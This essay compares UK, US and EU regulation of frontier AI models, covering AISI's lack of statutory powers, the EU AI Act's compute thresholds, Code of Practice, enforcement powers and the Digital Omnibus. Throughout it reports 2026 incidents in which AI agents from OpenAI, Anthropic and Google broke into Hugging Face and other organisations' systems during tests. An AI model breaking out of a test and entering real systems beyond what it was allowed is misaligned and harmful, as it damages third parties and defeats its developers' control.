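In 2025 ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed making UK AISI an independent regulator with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. A parliamentarian argued in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* that "everyone involved knows" the institute needs a statutory footing and regulatory powers. That was an exaggeration, since ministers had repeatedly avoided saying so.

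In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that expert regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and Baroness Lloyd gave a similar answer that October to a question about binding regulatory functions (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). When asked in April 2026 about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan again pointed to regulation at the point of use and described the institute's job as building an evidence base (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

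The government's answer does not work for the agents that hacked Hugging Face, because the harm happened during a test, before any regulator of hospitals or banks would have had a reason to look. On October 12, the UK AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

Many of the existing regulators that oversee AI at the point of use also lack the money, powers and technical knowledge to deal with it, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*, which otherwise saw many merits in the British approach.

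The blogger oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that events have strengthened the case for the law Labour promised. In 2024 that case rested largely on what AI might one day be able to do. By 2026 the chancellor had told banks to prepare for a major security event because of Anthropic's Mythos.

The main argument against giving UK AISI legal powers is that the institute could lose developers' cooperation. Developers now give its staff much deeper access than customers get. If the institute could fine them for what it found, they might give it less access, and their lawyers might insist on providing only what the law required. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

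UK AISI has chosen to keep cooperating with the industry. In its October article, it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to develop best practice jointly, which could later inform formal standards. It mentioned similar work by an American body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI, renamed again.

There is also a limit to what a British law could achieve. Most frontier developers are American, and a company that disliked the law could delay releasing its products in Britain or move staff out of London. The US government might object as well, because it has told CAISI to defend American companies against foreign regulation.

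Voluntary access has not worked reliably, which weakens the argument about cooperation. If the *Financial Times* was right, Anthropic withheld its latest model from UK AISI, without breaking any law, about three months after a minister had cited access to the company's models as evidence of Britain's influence. Goodwill seems to help more with getting deeper access to a model that a company is already willing to share than with getting a model it wants to withhold.

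Parliament could give UK AISI a legal basis and a right to test the most capable models before release, and leave penalties to another regulator. Companies would still have reasons to cooperate beyond the legal minimum, because the institute finds flaws that they want to fix. The separation would not be perfect, since companies would know that the regulator would want to see the test results.

A statute could also make the institute more accountable. On September 7 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked for a meeting in July but received no confirmation until that week. Parliament could require UK AISI to give evidence to MPs and to report regularly on which developers had granted access and which had refused. The reports would make refusals public without relying on leaks to newspapers, though they would not force companies to hand over models.

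## The EU's binding rules compared with the US and UK approaches

The European Commission can order an AI company to hand over a model for testing and fine it if it refuses. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can do that. But the Commission got this power only in August 2026, and the first two companies it is likely to investigate may be able to argue that the law does not cover what they did.

### How generative AI changed the draft

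The European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act on June 14, 2023. This version added duties for developers of foundation models of any size. They would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. They would have to document each model and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

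The Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council. By October negotiators were discussing a tiered system with stricter duties for the most powerful models, but in November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models of any size. In a joint paper, they proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about their models, with no sanctions at first. They argued that the danger came from how people applied AI, not from the technology itself. British ministers had made the same argument in their white paper that March.

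France and Germany also had companies to protect. Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were among the few European developers of large models, and a former French digital minister, Cédric O, was advising Mistral. But regulating only applications, as they wanted, would have put the duties on the organizations least able to carry them out. A hospital or bank that builds on someone else's model usually cannot retrain it or test it for dangerous abilities.

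Negotiators reached a compromise late on December 8, 2023, after about 36 hours of talks over three days. Under it, all developers of general-purpose models would have fairly light duties, and only those with the most capable models would have strict ones. Few models other than GPT-4 were then thought to be above the threshold for strict duties, so Mistral avoided them for the time being. The three governments also got the codes they wanted, but as a way of complying with a law enforced by fines.

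### What the Act requires of model developers

The duties for all developers of general-purpose models are mainly about information. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a page with the current legal text, lists four:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and show it to the authorities on request
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
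- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. The Act classes a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model is an exception.

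The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the rest of the Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming, and to assess and reduce the risks. Developers must also protect the models and the computers they run on from attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

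The Commission's enforcement announcement, reprinted in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*, lists the main risks as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Trump's June 2026 order, by comparison, selects models only by their hacking ability.

Many of these duties resemble what companies promised the White House in 2023, including testing, security and sharing information with the government. Under the Act, companies cannot drop these duties while they sell the model in the EU. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. A company usually knows how much computation it has planned, so the Commission may hear about a model while it is still in training, as American officials did under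 Biden's order.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not define what counts as an adequate evaluation or an acceptable risk. It leaves those details to a code of practice, which was due by May 2, 2025. The Commission published it on July 10, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted it with comments from roughly 1,000 participants.

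The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. These developers must write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks they would not accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They generally also need outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

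The Code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, and ten days for a death.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

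No major Chinese developer was on that list. The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no European business. The Commission can order such a company to withdraw an open-weight model, but people who have already downloaded it will keep their copies.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Models already on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. For the first year the Commission could not fine companies for breaking the model rules, so in practice it depended on their cooperation, much as Britain did.

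### One model under three rules

Suppose that a company trains a model with 10^12 parameters, or weights, on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens of text. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations

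A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would have been classed as having systemic risk under EU law, because it used nine times the threshold of 10^25. Its developer would not have had to report it under Biden's order, which set the reporting threshold at 10^26.

Fairly small design changes can alter the result. Many developers now build models that use only some of their parameters for any one token. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters per token, training it would take about a tenth of the computation, even though it would be just as large and trained on just as much text. The EU also adds up the computation from the methods a developer uses to improve the model before release, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Further training can therefore push a model over a threshold.

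| Version of the model | Training operations | EU threshold (10^25) | Revoked US threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters in use | 9 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| A tenth of the parameters in use for each token | 9 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| All parameters in use, plus 2 × 10^25 operations of further training | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

Trump's order covers any model that does well enough on a classified hacking test, regardless of these figures. The second version might pass if its developer had trained it mostly on software flaws, and the third might fail if its developer had concentrated on medicine.

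Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model's legal classification depends on its capabilities, and the amount of computation used to train it only creates a presumption about them. The Commission can change the computation threshold or add benchmarks without passing a new law, and it is reviewing the current figure of 10^25 operations, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. It could therefore add a capability test like the American one, ideally covering more than hacking, and keep the threshold as an early warning.

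### What the Commission can do

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to take three steps against a developer. It can demand documents and other information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it. It can then require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.

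Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm newsletter, 2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

The Commission can also accept a developer's offer to reduce a risk and make that offer binding. This could be one of the Act's more useful powers, because it combines the speed of a voluntary commitment with a penalty for breaking it. The White House could not make the companies' 2023 promises binding in this way.

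The Next Web also reported that the Commission can demand to evaluate a model before its release in the EU. This is doubtful, because the Act defines a provider as a company that has put a model on the market and largely excludes testing before that point. The Act does not require developers to get approval before release. The Commission may be able to withdraw a dangerous model from sale, but it has no general power to block a model's release.

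### Who does the work

Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to an Agence Europe report on an answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, to a question about Anthropic's Mythos. UK AISI had more than 100 technical researchers at the end of 2025. The AI Office, which has the strongest legal powers, therefore seems to have far fewer people to examine models than UK AISI, which has no legal powers.

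According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts can help the office and formally alert it to a systemic risk. The European Commission lists Bengio and Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, as members. Most of the panel work at universities, so they can advise the office but cannot replace full-time testers.

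### The first cases

The AI Office began by looking into the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic agents in summer 2026. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

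Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Google had disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The accounts of the planned investigations do not mention Google.

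### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the break-ins. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* supports a narrow reading of the Act, pointing out that its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release.

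The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so the Commission could reply that it does not protect a company that was testing a model it already sold in the EU. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", and the agents attacked real organisations. But the companies could answer that they had planned a simulation and that its failure did not turn it into a real-world test.

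The text on systemic risk is more helpful to the Commission because it requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, also states that an exception for purely internal uses does not extend to models with systemic risk. However, that passage is about using a model inside a company, and a court might treat testing differently.

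The Commission's case looks fairly strong if the model was already on sale in the EU, and much weaker if it was not. OpenAI may also have an argument about timing, because it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, before the Commission could fine anyone.

The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026), Maarten Herbosch, a member of the Commission's expert panel, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that companies may not have to report future ones. The Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death, serious harm to property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. An agent that entered a hospital's network and left without doing damage might not meet the definition, even though regulators would want to know about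 it.

Lawmakers wrote the EU's rules for general-purpose models assuming that the danger would mostly begin when a company released a model. If the companies win the argument about testing, the Commission, much like British regulators, will deal with AI mainly once people are using it.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, after consultations had shown problems with putting the Act into practice. The Commission wanted to tie the start of some rules to the availability of technical standards. The European Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

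The biggest change was a delay for high-risk uses of AI. Rules for uses such as recruitment and exam scoring moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products moved by a year, to August 2, 2028. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of these rules would have applied.

The Omnibus did not weaken the duties for general-purpose models or postpone their enforcement, and it made the Act stricter in places. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people without their consent, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. According to netlaw.bg, the AI Office also became the only supervisor of certain AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.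 This means more work for a small staff.

The Omnibus, which mainly gave companies more time to comply, took about eight months to go from proposal to law, compared with more than three years for the original Act. The EU institutions can therefore change the law quickly when they agree.

### The three systems in December 2026

The table compares British policy and American federal policy with the EU's rules for models with systemic risk. It leaves out California's SB 53, which is binding but is a state law.

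| | European Union | United States (federal) | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding regulation | Voluntary scheme under an executive order, plus a company accord | Voluntary agreements |
| What triggers it | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | A classified benchmark of hacking ability | Nothing in law; UK AISI chooses models and asks for access |
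| Testing before release | The developer must evaluate the model; the Code requires a report by release | Government preview of up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | By UK AISI, if the developer agrees |
| Who tests | The developer and, under the Code, usually outside evaluators; the AI Office can run its own tests | Security agencies and CAISI | UK AISI |
| Publication | Summary of training content; most safety information stays confidential | Terms of the preview unpublished; CAISI reportedly told to stop publishing reviews | UK AISI publishes some results |
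| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None for declining | None for declining |
| Power over a release | Can restrict or withdraw a model; no prior approval | None under the order | None |

The EU's rules have the most legal force, but the EU does not lead on testing or publication. Its law relies mainly on developers to test their own models, whereas UK AISI and CAISI have several years' experience of testing models themselves. Confidentiality rules also cover the information the AI Office collects, so the public has so far learned more about the dangers of particular models from UK AISI than from the Commission.

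The British and American systems also differ more than the word "voluntary" suggests. After Washington's treatment of Anthropic, US government requests carry a threat that UK requests do not.

### The case against the EU's approach

Critics most often complain that the Act makes Europe less competitive. Three days after the December 2023 deal, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the main rules. The Commission partly accepted their argument when it proposed the Omnibus.

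Companies incurred costs before any high-risk rule applied because they had to prepare for deadlines without finished standards. Fixed compliance costs are also harder for a small business to bear than for Google. The European Commission is worried about Europe's position too, and wrote in July 2026 that the EU must keep investing in "sovereign advanced AI capabilities" (European Commission, 2026).

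The AI Act is unlikely to explain why Europe has so few frontier developers. American companies were already well ahead when it came into force in August 2024, and they had far more capital and computing power. The high-risk rules that businesses disliked most do not yet apply. The strict rules for models also cover these American companies when they sell in Europe, so those companies gain no advantage over Mistral there. Apple and Meta delayed AI products in the EU in 2024 mainly because of competition and privacy law.

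The claim that the law ages quickly has better support. ChatGPT had already made the Commission's first draft outdated. The threshold that covered perhaps one or two models in 2023 now covers many more, and the drafters apparently did not foresee agents that hack their way out of a test. The Commission can update the threshold and the Code fairly easily, but changing the research exemption would require new legislation.

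An outdated law can also mislead people. When Virkkunen or her colleagues say Europe already has the rules it needs, voters may assume that someone checks a model before it reaches them. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that current safeguards were "entirely inadequate".

### The case against relying on promises

Voluntary commitments have mostly failed when keeping them went against a company's interests. Most of the developers that promised early access to their models at Bletchley were slow to give it, and eight of the 20 Seoul signatories published no safety framework.

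The AI Office's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic allow a more direct comparison of voluntary and binding approaches, because it tried both with the same companies on the same subject. It found the information they volunteered insufficient, then sent formal requests, with fines for incomplete or misleading answers, and both companies replied. This suggests that companies provide more information when the law requires it, although nobody outside the Commission and the companies knows how good the replies are.

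Defenders of the voluntary approach can answer that companies' promises produced results years before the Act did. UK AISI was testing unreleased models by early 2024, while the Commission could not demand access to one until August 2026.

### Whether companies behaved differently

The best evidence that government initiatives have changed AI companies' conduct comes from voluntary testing, in which CAISI and UK AISI found specific faults that OpenAI and Anthropic then fixed. The EU cannot yet cite a comparable case involving a frontier model.

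So far, the Act has produced mostly commitments and paperwork. Signatories of the Code accepted outside evaluation and deadlines for reporting incidents, which are more specific than anything they had promised in Seoul. Even xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments, accepted the safety chapter. According to Agence Europe, Anthropic also offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos before access became mandatory. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the offer, but Anthropic was giving other defenders early access at the time and might have made the offer anyway.

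The effects of the two approaches are hard to separate because the same few companies are subject to both. A safety framework that Google writes to meet the Seoul commitments also helps it comply with the Code and with California's law. Companies also seldom train a separate model for each market, so a safeguard they add for the Commission will often protect users in Britain and the United States.

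Neither the EU's rules nor the US and UK approaches prevented the break-ins of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had made the White House commitments in 2023, had agreements with the US and UK government institutes, and had signed the EU's Code a year before the break-ins.
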